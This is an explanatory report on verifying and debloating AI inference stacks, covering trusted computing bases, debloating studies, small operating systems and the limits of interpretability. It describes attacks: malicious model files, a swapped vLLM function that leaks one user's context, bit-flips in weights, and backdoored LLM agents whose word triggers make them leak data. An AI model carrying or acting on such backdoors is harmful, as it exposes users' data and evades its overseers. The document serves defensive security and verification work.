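# Verifying and Minimising AI Software Stacks for Sensitive Deployments

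## What is in an AI software stack, and what do sensitive deployments need from it?

An AI software stack is everything that runs to produce a model's output, from the firmware on the chips up to the program that answers users. It includes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model computes. Most operators install the stack as supplied, but an aircraft manufacturer, an agency with a classified network or a treaty inspector must know what it contains, that it does its job, and that it does nothing else. Verification means establishing those things, and minimisation means removing what the job does not need. Engineers have practised both on ordinary software for half a century. AI stacks are harder to verify and minimise, partly because they are so large and partly because much of what they can do comes from the weights, which nobody can read as a program.

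### One request, layer by layer

*Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes how vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, handles a request, based on its code from August 2025. An inference server is the program that loads a model, receives requests and returns outputs. If a user asks the model to complete the sentence "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first turns the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. A scheduler puts the request in a queue and decides which waiting requests to run together in the next step. In the forward pass, the model uses the tokens to compute a score for every possible next token. The server picks one according to the user's settings, appends it and repeats the process until the answer reaches a length limit or the model produces an end marker. The server then turns the tokens back into text and sends the reply.

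Most of the arithmetic happens in the layers below vLLM. vLLM is built on PyTorch, a framework in which developers describe a model as a series of mathematical operations. PyTorch calls on GPU libraries such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, place at the boundary between software and devices. These libraries supply GPU kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor and each perform an operation such as a matrix multiplication. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a clean division of work in which the CPU schedules, batches and issues GPU kernels but rarely inspects the content of the data it moves, while the GPU does the computing.

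A GPU kernel reaches the GPU through the driver. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA hardware. A program calls CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface. The driver translates the call into hardware commands, writes them to a buffer in memory, adds the buffer's address to a queue, and then writes to a register called the doorbell, which triggers the GPU to fetch the commands. One part of the driver runs inside the operating system and handles privileged jobs such as mapping memory. NVIDIA opened the source of that part in 2022, but most of the logic is in the other part, which remains closed. To see the commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the open part, set a hardware watchpoint on the doorbell and freeze the process each time the driver wrote to it.

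The GPU also contains small processors that run their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* describes one that takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver; its firmware comes as files in the driver package. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, a separate security processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature on this firmware before launching it. Gu and colleagues had to piece this together, and they could not determine which processor sets up the chip's protected mode, because a company talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones and the code is closed.

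All of this runs on the operating system, which shares the machine among programs, and in a cloud also on the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Shi and colleagues give sizes for much of the stack, but their figures overlap because PyTorch is one of vLLM's dependencies.

| Layer | Job | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server (vLLM), with tokenizer | Queues requests, runs the token-by-token loop | 146,000, or 3.6 million with dependencies |
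| Framework (PyTorch) | Turns the model's description into GPU operations | 2.4 million |
| GPU libraries and GPU kernels | Do the arithmetic | No separate count |
| CUDA runtime | Passes calls to the driver | Unknown |
| CUDA driver | Turns calls into hardware commands | 1.4 million |
| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the GPU | No count |
| Host Linux, hypervisor and other cloud software | Share and divide the machine | Over 30 million (estimate) |

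The table omits the weights because they are not code. At start-up, vLLM builds the model's architecture with empty layers, then fills them with weights from a file. The weights then sit in GPU memory, where the stack layers below the framework treat them as bytes to move and multiply. If an operator swaps the file for another of the same shape, the system behaves differently even though no code has changed.

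The separation between code and data can fail in both directions. In versions of vLLM before 0.8.0, a malicious model file could make the server run an attacker's code. Faulty code can also corrupt the weights. Banerjee and colleagues sketch an attack in which a crafted prompt triggers a library bug that makes the machine access the same memory rows repeatedly, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows that hold weights. The model then gives wrong answers even though its file is unchanged.

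### What "verified" can mean

A supplier who calls such a stack "verified" may have answered any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

An operator can confirm the identity of a machine's software by comparing a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of what the machine has loaded, with the hash of the approved version. Attestation, in which hardware signs the measurement, extends this check to a distant machine. A matching hash does not show whether the software is good. If an operator had approved a vLLM release from before 0.8.0, its hash would have matched despite the release's security hole.

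Whether a system meets its specification and whether it does anything else are separate questions, and aviation has worked out how they differ. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) explains the Overarching Properties, a general basis for approving aircraft systems drawn up by a working group that grew out of a US Federal Aviation Administration workshop. "Intent" requires that the written record of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what people need. "Correctness" requires that the system matches that record under foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" requires that any part the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact on safety. A system can therefore match its specification and still be wrong, because the specification was wrong. Innocuity, read strictly, permits extra parts as long as they are harmless, which is a weaker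 requirement than having no extra parts.

One case in Daw and Holloway's list is a small neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its assessors established innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they could not show that the data were representative. Whether the network counts as verified therefore depends on which of these properties "verified" refers to.

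A reviewer who reads all of a program's source code and finds nothing wrong is still relying on whoever built the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Ken Thompson made this problem famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which describes a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserts a back door whenever the compiler processes the login program. The other inserts both additions whenever the compiler processes a clean copy of its own source code. After one round, the attacker can remove the additions from the source, and each new compiler will still contain them. GPU firmware puts operators in a similar position today. NVIDIA's signature shows that the firmware comes from NVIDIA, but outsiders mostly have to trust NVIDIA about what the firmware does.

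### Trusted computing base, attack surface, unused functionality

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The official US definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, is all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, since it means that people have to rely on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. The base depends on the security claim, so one stack can have several.

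Shi and colleagues used the model-file vulnerability in vLLM to replace a single function, which looks up where the GPU keeps each user's stored context, so that it always returned the location of the first user's context. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting with their own name, and both got a reply that began "Hello, Alice!", even though every GPU kernel involved was genuine. Their remedy, GIFT, lets the inference server handle only encrypted user data. A separate monitor of 5,600 lines decrypts the data just before they enter the GPU and tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory.

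One version of GIFT runs the monitor inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed so that other software on the machine cannot read or change its memory. The trusted computing base for the claim that one user's data cannot reach another then consists of that hardware, a cut-down Linux of a million lines, the CUDA driver, the monitor, and the CUDA runtime, whose length is unknown. It no longer includes vLLM, its dependencies or the host's 30 million lines, which reduces the counted code from some 36 million lines to about 2.4 million. But Shi and colleagues leave the integrity of the answers out of scope. An operator who also needs the answers to be right has to put the inference server and the weights back into the base.

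NIST defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A large base can have a small attack surface. GIFT, for example, has 2.4 million lines of code but exposes 32 interfaces. The surface can also grow when engineers add protection. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's protected mode sends data between processor and GPU along several paths, each with its own format. Each path needs its own defence, but the designers used several so that existing software would keep working.

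Unused functionality is anything a stack can do that the deployment does not need. For example, vLLM supports Google's TPU chips, speech and image models, and spreading one model over many machines, but an operator who runs a single text model on a single GPU needs none of these. This functionality is in specific parts of the code, so an engineer can list the files, the functions and the 244 dynamic libraries that vLLM imports, see which of them run, and try deleting the others. The next section reports the results.

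An unneeded ability in the weights has no file or function of its own. For example, a model deployed to summarise maintenance logs may also be able to write convincing phishing emails. Both tasks run through the same GPU kernels and, in a standard model, the same weights, since the server applies all of them to produce each token, as Gordic notes. A record of which code ran would therefore look much the same for either task. Shi and colleagues see an advantage in the GPU kernels used in serving being fixed in advance and having few branches, because this makes them easy to analyse. That helps with tracking whose data goes where, but the lack of branches makes unwanted abilities hard to find. An engineer can remove an ability from a conventional program by finding its branch and cutting it, whereas in a model the difference between writing a log summary and a phishing email is in the arithmetic.

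### What the operators fear

Aircraft makers worry about failures that can happen without an attacker. A function nobody asked for might become active in flight, or a learned function that passed its tests might meet a runway or a kind of weather that was missing from its training data. Makers would like to specify the intended behaviour in full and trace every part of the system back to that specification, but the specification is hard to write for a function trained from examples.

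Running an AI stack on a classified network raises the confinement problem, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined in 1975 as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them. An AI stack is a borrowed program with strangers' code in every layer, and it is useful only if it can read the classified data. The operator also fears backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a secret trigger is present. IFP, a US think tank, observes that backdoors planted by an adversary for use in wartime do not reduce a company's peacetime profits. Commercial pressure alone is therefore a poor way to find them.

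A treaty inspector works on a machine that belongs to the other side. The inspector fears that the host will run approved software during the visit and different software the rest of the time, or rig a measuring device to give reassuring readings. The host fears that the inspector's equipment will carry secrets out. The aircraft maker can usually settle who vouches for its software by pointing to its own records and its regulator, but the inspector and the host may have no one they both trust to do this.

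### Why a stack should be both small and checked

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also set out eight design principles for secure systems. The one most relevant to AI stacks is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design small and simple. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate. This matters more for security than for most other qualities of software. Users complain when a feature fails, but normal use rarely exposes a security hole because ordinary users never try it. Someone has to search for it, which takes longer when there is more code.

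AI stacks may be impossible to verify fully at their present size. Banerjee and colleagues judged in 2024 that verifying the large codebases of AI systems was infeasible, because the computation is difficult, interactions between libraries are hard to model, and the code keeps changing. Their judgement was about the effort required, which depends on the size of the code. A large codebase also helps attackers. The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, quoted in Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, excess attack surface becomes a liability 10 to 100 times as large.

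Much smaller designs exist. Nano-vLLM, which Neutree's *Understanding LLM Inference Engines* explains, implements the core ideas of vLLM in about 1,200 lines of Python, though even a small server on a GPU needs the same driver and firmware. On small devices, more can be cut. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports a design that moves the neural-network library out of the processor's protected area, leaving only code for tasks such as validation, memory management and cryptography inside. This reduces the trusted code from 34,865 lines to 1,523, a length that doesn't change with the model.

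But a small stack that nobody checks gives little protection. Unmitigated Risk describes a tiny signing service. An attacker who replaces it with an equally tiny lookalike gains all of its access, and has less to forge than with a large service. The months reviewers spent on the original don't prevent this, because the lookalike is running instead.

Checking the software's identity without reducing the amount of code has the opposite problem. The operator knows exactly which 36 million lines are on the machine, but the vulnerability is still somewhere among them. That knowledge also goes out of date. Shi and colleagues counted 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year, about 20 a day, and any change that reaches the installed files produces a new measurement. Somebody then has to decide whether to approve it, and the amount of code largely determines whether they read it or approve out of habit.

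## How much of the code is unused, and can it be removed safely?

Most of the code in an AI stack never runs in any one deployment. Researchers found that unused files make up between a third and four fifths of the software's size, and that usually more than 90% of its functions are unused. They have also deleted most of that code, and the same models still gave the same answers. It is harder to tell whether the smaller stack is safe, because nobody can test every input and some of the most dangerous code has to stay.

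### Counting unused files

Operators often receive an AI stack as a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries and system files it needs. *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) introduces MMLB, a framework for measuring bloat, and uses it to examine 15 containers from TensorFlow, PyTorch and NVIDIA. MMLB runs a container on its intended job, such as training an image classifier, and logs the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system. A program must make a system call to open a file, so the log records which files the job used. MMLB then copies the container, keeping only those files. Everything left out counts as bloat, and removing it is called debloating.

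Unused files took up between 36% and 80% of each container's size, and more than half in 13 of the 15 containers. One PyTorch container for fine-tuning a language model shrank from 8.5 gigabytes to 1.7. In several containers, the job used little of NVIDIA's 1.55-gigabyte cuDNN library beyond a single 155-kilobyte file. Zhang and colleagues compared three of the reduced containers with the originals and got the same accuracy.

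They also ran a scanner that compares the installed packages with the public list of known vulnerabilities. Deleting the unused files removed between 66% and 99% of the reported vulnerabilities, but the gain in security is less impressive than those percentages. The container with the 99% reduction started with 887 reports, and 462 of them belonged to linux-libc-dev, a package of header files needed for compiling C programs. Header files don't run, so deleting them takes very little away from an attacker.

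More worryingly, the reduction removed 76% of the reports across all 15 containers but only 21% of those rated critical. Several containers share an image, so these totals include some reports more than once, but the standard TensorFlow image shows the same pattern on its own. Its reports fell from 1,612 to 425, while its critical reports fell only from 13 to 12.

Very few of the reports concerned machine-learning packages, although these made up 53% to 97% of the containers' size. Zhang and colleagues left open whether these packages are safer than others or have had less scrutiny.

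The images date from 2020 to 2022, before vLLM existed. *Debloating Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2025), the doctoral thesis of the study's lead author, provides newer measurements. It describes BLAFS, a container file system that records which files a running container opens and removes the rest. Zhang tested it on the 20 most downloaded containers from the Docker Hub registry, four machine-learning containers, and ten small cloud functions. BLAFS removed up to 95% of a container's size and up to 89% of its known vulnerabilities. These are best cases, so they don't show whether the typical AI container has become less bloated since 2022.

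### Looking inside the libraries

MMLB keeps a whole file if the job opens it, even if the job needs only one function in it. This is important for AI because most of what remained in the reduced containers was a few dozen very large shared libraries, which are files of machine code that several programs can load. *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) examines the code inside these libraries with a tool called Negativa-ML.

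For code that runs on the CPU, the tool records which functions a workload calls and erases the others. GPU code is more difficult. NVIDIA publishes no specification of how libraries store it, and a tool cannot easily watch what the GPU executes. Negativa-ML gets around both problems by watching the CPU instead:

1. Before the CPU can launch a GPU kernel, the CUDA driver has to call a function named cuModuleGetFunction with the GPU kernel's name. Negativa-ML hooks this call and writes the name down. The call happens once per GPU kernel, however often the GPU kernel runs, so the recording is fairly cheap. It slowed one training run by 41%, whereas NVIDIA's own profiler slowed it by 126%.
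2. Libraries store GPU kernels in binary blocks, each compiled for one type of GPU. An NVIDIA utility lists the GPU kernels in every block, and a block's number in that list gives its position in the file.
3. Negativa-ML keeps a block if it matches the GPU in the machine and contains at least one recorded name. It keeps the block whole, because one GPU kernel can launch another without involving the CPU. The hook misses such launches, but NVIDIA's compiler puts both GPU kernels in the same block.
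4. The tool overwrites everything else with zeros and adjusts the file so that the surviving code still loads at its original memory addresses.

Zhang and Ali-Eldin tested this on ten workloads in four frameworks, with more than 300 shared libraries in total. The workloads covered training and inference (running a trained model). Below are some of the inference results, all from one NVIDIA T4 GPU.

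| Framework | Model | Libraries | Size before | Size removed | CPU functions removed | GPU blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | MobileNetV2 (images) | 111 | 3.6 GB | 55% | 93% | 98% |
| TensorFlow | MobileNetV2 (images) | 251 | 3.1 GB | 47% | 65% | 99% |
| vLLM | Llama 2 (text) | 170 | 3.9 GB | 48% | 93% | 97% |
| Transformers | Llama 2 (text) | 98 | 2.9 GB | 53% | 92% | 97% |

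Libraries shrank by similar amounts on a newer H100 GPU, and on eight A100s with nine other language models. Zhang and Ali-Eldin reran each of the ten workloads with the reduced libraries and got essentially identical outputs.

Over 80% of the removed GPU blocks were deleted because NVIDIA or the framework's developers had compiled them for another type of GPU. One PyTorch library contained code for six types. Removing these blocks is about as safe as a deletion can be, since they cannot load on this machine whatever the users type. Removing the others is riskier. In the vLLM run, Negativa-ML kept about 230 blocks and removed more than 800 that matched the GPU, only because the test run had not called them.

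### Six blocks and a long document

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A library contains three blocks of GPU kernels, A, B and C, each compiled for both the T4 and the H100. The kernels in A multiply matrices for prompts of ordinary length, those in B handle another step of the model, and those in C multiply matrices for very long prompts. The operator has a T4 and profiles the server with ordinary prompts, so the hook records kernel names from A and B only. Negativa-ML erases all three H100 versions because they don't match the GPU, and the T4 version of C because nothing called it. The operator repeats the test prompts, gets identical answers and puts the server into service without the kernels for very long prompts.

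A month later, a user pastes in a very long document. The library picks a GPU kernel from block C and tries to get it from the driver, but the block now contains only zeros. Most likely the driver reports an error and the request fails. If the server's code doesn't handle that error, the whole server may stop, and other users' requests would fail too. With an erased CPU function, the program might corrupt some data before it crashes, because x86 processors treat a pair of zero bytes as a valid instruction that changes a value in memory.

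Zhang and Ali-Eldin did not test inputs outside the profile. Their Llama 2 runs used manually entered input and a batch size of one. They did measure the overlap between pairs of workloads in PyTorch's main GPU library, as the number of functions or kernels both workloads use divided by the number either uses. The overlap was 0.73 to 0.96 for CPU functions. For GPU kernels, it was 0.42 between training and running the same image model in PyTorch, and below 0.15 for most other pairs. An operator who changes the model or the task therefore needs a new profile. The operator in the example needed to know how much the choice of GPU kernels varies between prompts on the same server, and this has not been measured.

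### What a profile cannot prove

A profile records code that ran, so it cannot prove that the remaining code will never be needed. It may also miss some of the code that did run. In his thesis, Zhang used 21 applications to compare four existing tools that trace calls into shared libraries. The best tool scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and false calls lower the score. His own tracer, RTrace, scored at least 0.92 on every test. A debloating tool that relies on a trace will still delete any function the tracer missed, even though the program uses it.

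The alternative is static analysis, in which a tool reads the code to work out which functions any input could reach. The source code for much of an AI stack is unavailable, because NVIDIA keeps libraries such as cuDNN and cuBLAS closed. Tools can analyse the machine code instead, but *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) calls the available techniques inherently imprecise.

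Brown and colleagues tested 10 debloating tools on 20 ordinary programs, the broadest independent test so far. On programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable result in only 22% of attempts. The researchers then used their own tool, DIFFER, to compare the behaviour of each original program with that of its reduced version. Only 13% of all attempts had produced a sound and robust program. By their measures, security did not improve much either.

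Tests like these share a weakness with the tools, since a test suite can reveal only the mistakes that its own inputs trigger. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* by comparing the results of existing debloating tools with versions made by hand. Two researchers independently went through 11 programs, including the web server nginx, and kept only the code that a chosen feature needed, along with its error handling. Their versions agreed almost perfectly.

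Tools that delete whatever the test cases did not run removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. The deleted code included error handling, which is hard to trigger in a test, and the locks that stop parallel threads from interfering with one another. A program without its locks can pass every test and then fail under heavy load, which is a problem for an inference server that must handle many requests at once. Static tools, however, usually left the program working but kept code from up to 100% of the functions that should have been removed.

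The hand-made versions also give an idea of how much code anyone could remove. An nginx that only serves fixed files can lose 56% of its code. The text editor sed, set up to run scripts supplied by the user, can lose only 8%, because a script may use almost any of its features. More code can be removed when the input is more restricted. An operator of an inference server can therefore make deletion safer by fixing the model, the GPU, the longest permitted prompt and the largest batch, then profiling with prompts and batches at those limits as well as mid-sized ones. Deleting code for other GPUs, or a compiler that the server never calls, requires much less care.

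Some designs let a program regain access to code or files it turns out to need. *Combined Static Analysis and Machine Learning Prediction for Application Debloating* (Porter, Khan and colleagues, 2024) leaves all the code in the program but makes most of it unable to run. A small model predicts which functions the program is about to call, and the system enables only those. If the program calls something else, the system allows the call only if the source code permits that sequence of calls. On standard benchmarks this slowed programs by 8.9%. The method requires source code, and a reviewer still has to read all the code, although aviation certifiers have rules for code that stays on board but cannot run. BLAFS instead fetches missing files from a remote store. An isolated network would need to keep such a store inside its own perimeter, and somebody would have to vet its contents.

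### Why fewer bytes need not mean fewer ways in

Even removing exactly the unused code may do little for security, because an attacker needs a flaw in code that their input can reach. Brown and colleagues consider the number of known vulnerabilities a tool removes to be a flawed measure, though many debloating papers use it. The header files in the TensorFlow container illustrate the problem.

Unreachable code can still help an attacker who has found a way to hijack the program. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker builds a malicious program by chaining together gadgets, which are short instruction sequences already in memory. Many debloating papers therefore report how many gadgets their tools removed. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that a lower count may not improve security if one useful chain of gadgets survives. Some static tools can increase the count because they make specialised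 copies of functions. Nearly three quarters of the bytes that Negativa-ML removed from vLLM's libraries were GPU code, which cannot supply gadgets for an attack on the CPU.

### Building small from the start

An operator can also build a stack without the unused code instead of removing it later. One method is to compile a single model into its own program. The compiler generates code only for the operations that the model uses, and writes in the size of each layer as a constant. The resulting program has no scheduler for unused features and no general-purpose code for interpreting unfamiliar model files. The operator has to rebuild the program for each new model and trust the compiler, a risk Thompson's lecture warned about.

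A compact inference engine is less rigid, because it can load different models. Examples include Nano-vLLM, which has 1,200 lines of code, and candle, a minimalist framework in the programming language Rust. These engines replace only the top of the stack and still need an operating system underneath. Two recent projects have tried to shrink the operating system too, for use inside trusted execution environments.

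*Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) presents a small operating-system kernel for virtual machines that Intel's TDX hardware protects from the cloud provider. The kernel leaves the file system and network stack to the untrusted host and encrypts sensitive files before they leave the protected area. A configuration file lists the files that the program may open, much like the software allow-lists on classified networks. The paper compares the kernel with several builds of Linux and uses a code analyser to estimate how many points in each one read data that a malicious host could have tampered with.

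| Operating-system kernel | Lines of code compiled in | Points where untrusted host data enters |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.19, as in Ubuntu 22.04 | 2,048,000 | 15,628 |
| Linux 5.19, configured for Intel TDX | 2,046,000 | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1, configured for Firecracker (small cloud machines) | 1,067,000 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 177 |

The first two rows show that line count can be a poor measure of the attack surface. Intel's version of Linux has only about 2,000 fewer lines than Ubuntu's, but 93% fewer points where the host can interfere. Halving the code for Firecracker then removed fewer than 200 more of these points.

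The remaining entry points matter. In an attack called Heckler, a malicious host sent a protected machine an old type of interrupt that Linux mistook for a request from a program, which could give the attacker complete control. Linux's developers have since patched the flaw. Gramine-TDX was never vulnerable because it ignores that interrupt. Its designers estimate that only 5,000 of its 57,000 lines need security analysis and hardening against the host, few enough for a small team to read.

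The AI frameworks that Kuvaiskii and colleagues ran on Gramine-TDX, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and candle, slowed by less than 10% on average, though PyTorch slowed by up to 24% when it used many threads. Files copied at only 5% to 6% of normal speed, so a large weights file would probably take a long time to load. More seriously, Gramine-TDX runs only one process and cannot use a GPU. It is therefore limited to models small enough to run on a CPU, such as the compressed Llama model that the researchers ran in candle.

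*SEED*, by Jarkas, Ko and colleagues, describes a system designed to keep ordinary containers working on AMD's protected virtual machines. It combines a trimmed Linux kernel and the program that starts containers in one 22-megabyte file, compared with the 690 megabytes of trusted software the paper reports for a typical confidential virtual machine. The researchers removed code that a machine with a single user doesn't need. From the container-starting program, they removed code for sharing resources between tenants (5,500 lines), saving and restoring running containers (1,053) and filtering system calls (1,051), among other things, and its core library shrank from 26,529 lines to 14,708.

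SEED runs TensorFlow and PyTorch containers, and its designers describe it as small enough for a line-by-line audit. That seems optimistic for something that includes a Linux kernel. Deleting the filter on system calls also removes a limit on what a hijacked program can do, and moving the program that starts containers into the kernel removes a boundary that might have contained a flaw in that program.

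Both projects shrink the software beneath the AI framework but not the framework itself. Gramine-TDX treats exploitable applications as out of scope. Jarkas and colleagues state that SEED does not address flaws such as unsafe deserialisation, in which a program runs an attacker's code while rebuilding objects from a file or message. A PyTorch container on SEED therefore still contains all of PyTorch, including the code that reads model files.

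### The code that has to stay

That code has a poor record, and the model-file vulnerability that vLLM's developers fixed in 2025 is one example. Nathan Keys, a security researcher, describes a less obvious class of flaw in the abstract of a conference talk, *AI Security at Scale*. He found the same kinds of mistake across vLLM, the rival server SGLang, llama.cpp (a compact C++ engine), TensorFlow Lite, the ONNX model format and tools for quantization, which shrinks weights by storing them at lower precision. Some of his findings have entries in the public list of vulnerabilities, and maintainers have accepted fixes.

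Besides the weights, a model file gives the shape of each table of numbers, the position where each table starts, and, for a compressed model, how the weights divide into groups and which scaling factor belongs to each group. The loader passes these values to native code, which uses them as memory sizes, loop limits and addresses. Each value can be valid on its own but invalid in combination with the others. For instance, a file might supply 100 scaling factors and assign a weight to group 500. If the loader checks only that 500 is a whole number in a permitted range, the code that expands the weights will read memory far beyond the end of the table. In one public case involving the quantization tool GPTQModel, Keys traced values from a model file to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU.

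Reading outside a table is a smaller problem than running an attacker's code, and Keys separates suspicious source code from demonstrated impact. Still, his results suggest that the machine-learning packages in the container study probably had few reported vulnerabilities because few people had looked for them. Zhang and colleagues had left the reason open.

Debloating does not remove these flaws, because the loader runs every time the server starts and so every profile marks it as needed. llama.cpp's presence on the list also shows that a compact engine can have the same flaws as a large one. An operator can remove support for every file format except the one in use, and check that the values in the file are consistent with one another before native code reads them. A program compiled for a single model offers more protection, because the shapes are part of the program and an attacker who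 swaps the weights file cannot change them.

### Does AI bug-finding raise the price of unused code?

Dino Dai Zovi warns that AI could make excess attack surface 10 to 100 times as much of a liability. Unmitigated Risk adds that organisations used to be able to put off removing unneeded code for five years or so without consequence, but can't if the danger arrives within six months.

There is good evidence that attackers have become faster. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* reports that AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically increased dramatically within a few months, and that government and criminal hackers already use it. Automatic exploitation may matter more than automatic discovery, because it gives unskilled attackers abilities far beyond their own understanding. Czarniak's *Demystifying AI Exploits* (2026) cites a figure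 from the security company Mandiant showing that attacks on a flaw now begin, on average, seven days before its patch is released. The figure covers all kinds of software and does not isolate AI's contribution, but it supports Dai Zovi's remedy, because an operator who has already deleted the faulty feature is safe even before a patch exists.

The factor of 10 to 100 is a supposition, and it applies to attack surface rather than code. *OpenAnt* (2026) presents an open-source system that uses language models to find vulnerabilities. The system first identifies the code that outside input can reach, which cuts the amount to analyse by up to 97%. A model then plays an attacker under realistic constraints to test whether each suspected flaw is exploitable. An attacker with a similar tool would also skip most of the unreachable code. So AI has probably not made all of an AI stack's 36 million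 lines much more dangerous. It has done so for features that are both unneeded and reachable, and those are the ones to remove first. An example is an image decoder on a server that should only ever receive text.

According to Schneier on Security, open-source libraries are likely to be the most targeted, because flaws are easier to find in source code. That would include vLLM and PyTorch. Operators can also scan this code before attackers do, which is much harder with the closed parts of NVIDIA's driver.

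Removing unused features helps a lot when a team can't keep up with its known flaws. In an interview summarised in Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*, Niels Provos, who ran security at Google and Stripe, shows that finding unknown flaws doesn't require the most advanced models. He argues that this changes far less than the headlines suggest, because companies already have more vulnerabilities than they can cope with. He may well be right about the typical company, but a team with such a backlog has fewer flaws to fix when some disappear along with a feature, and no patches to test for the deleted code. The gain is larger still on an isolated or certified system, where even an urgent patch may have to wait for approval.

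## Can inspecting a trained model show everything it can do?

An inspector can often show that a model has a particular ability or backdoor, but no current method can show that it has no others. A model's weights contain no files or functions to list, so inspectors have to test the model, scan it for signs of tampering, or try to work out what its parts do. How much they learn from finding nothing depends on who trained the model and what kind of backdoor trigger they might have chosen.

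### Why weights do not divide into modules

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and uses the sum to compute the number it passes on, called its activation. If every neuron stood for one concept, an inspector could read the neurons like a parts list. In 2023, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Many of the others seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

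The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of them. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each neuron serves two concepts, so deleting neuron 1 to remove "cat" would also remove "chair". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million. Real abilities also use far more than two neurons. In one language model, a circuit of about a hundred neurons controls whether a verb agrees with its subject.

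Researchers have tried to recover the concepts with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as a mixture of "features", with only a few active at a time. The results have been disappointing. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

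Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread the evidence. In an October 2026 essay, which *I Can See Everything* quotes, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He also argues that a famous image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts simply detects V-shapes.

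Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models and different standards. For GPT-2 XL itself, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he found a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. At that rate, about 92,000 of the model's neurons would not have one. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

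Nanda's other objection matters more for verification. He suggests that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Cammarata may well be right that neurons are more readable than people thought. But a complete set of neuron labels wouldn't show everything a model can do with combinations of neurons, just as a dictionary doesn't list everything people can say with its words.

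### What a trillion tests can rule out

An inspector who can't read the weights can still test the model on many inputs. Suppose a backdoor opens when a request contains one particular 64-bit value, which is as long as eight plain characters. There are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, such values. At a million tests a second, a trillion random tests would take just under 12 days and have about a 5 in 100 million chance (10^12 / 2^64) of hitting the right one. Getting an even chance would take about 290,000 years at that rate, even if the inspector never repeated a value.

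If the model passed all trillion tests, the inspector could still be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in a trillion inputs of the kind tested. That is very strong evidence against accidental faults, provided that the test inputs resemble the ones in service, but almost no evidence that the model is safe from an attacker, who knows the 64 bits and can send them on the first try.

Backdoors planted in language models are often easier to set off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make agents (models that can call software tools) leak data. The models had 7 to 20 billion parameters. Combinations of ordinary words worked as triggers more than 94% of the time. The backdoor also fired on about 1% of 5,000 general-purpose queries when the trigger was one word, and on 0.1% when it was five words. Even 0.1% is five queries, so a tester might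 catch it, but only by checking what the agent did with its tools. The models' scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

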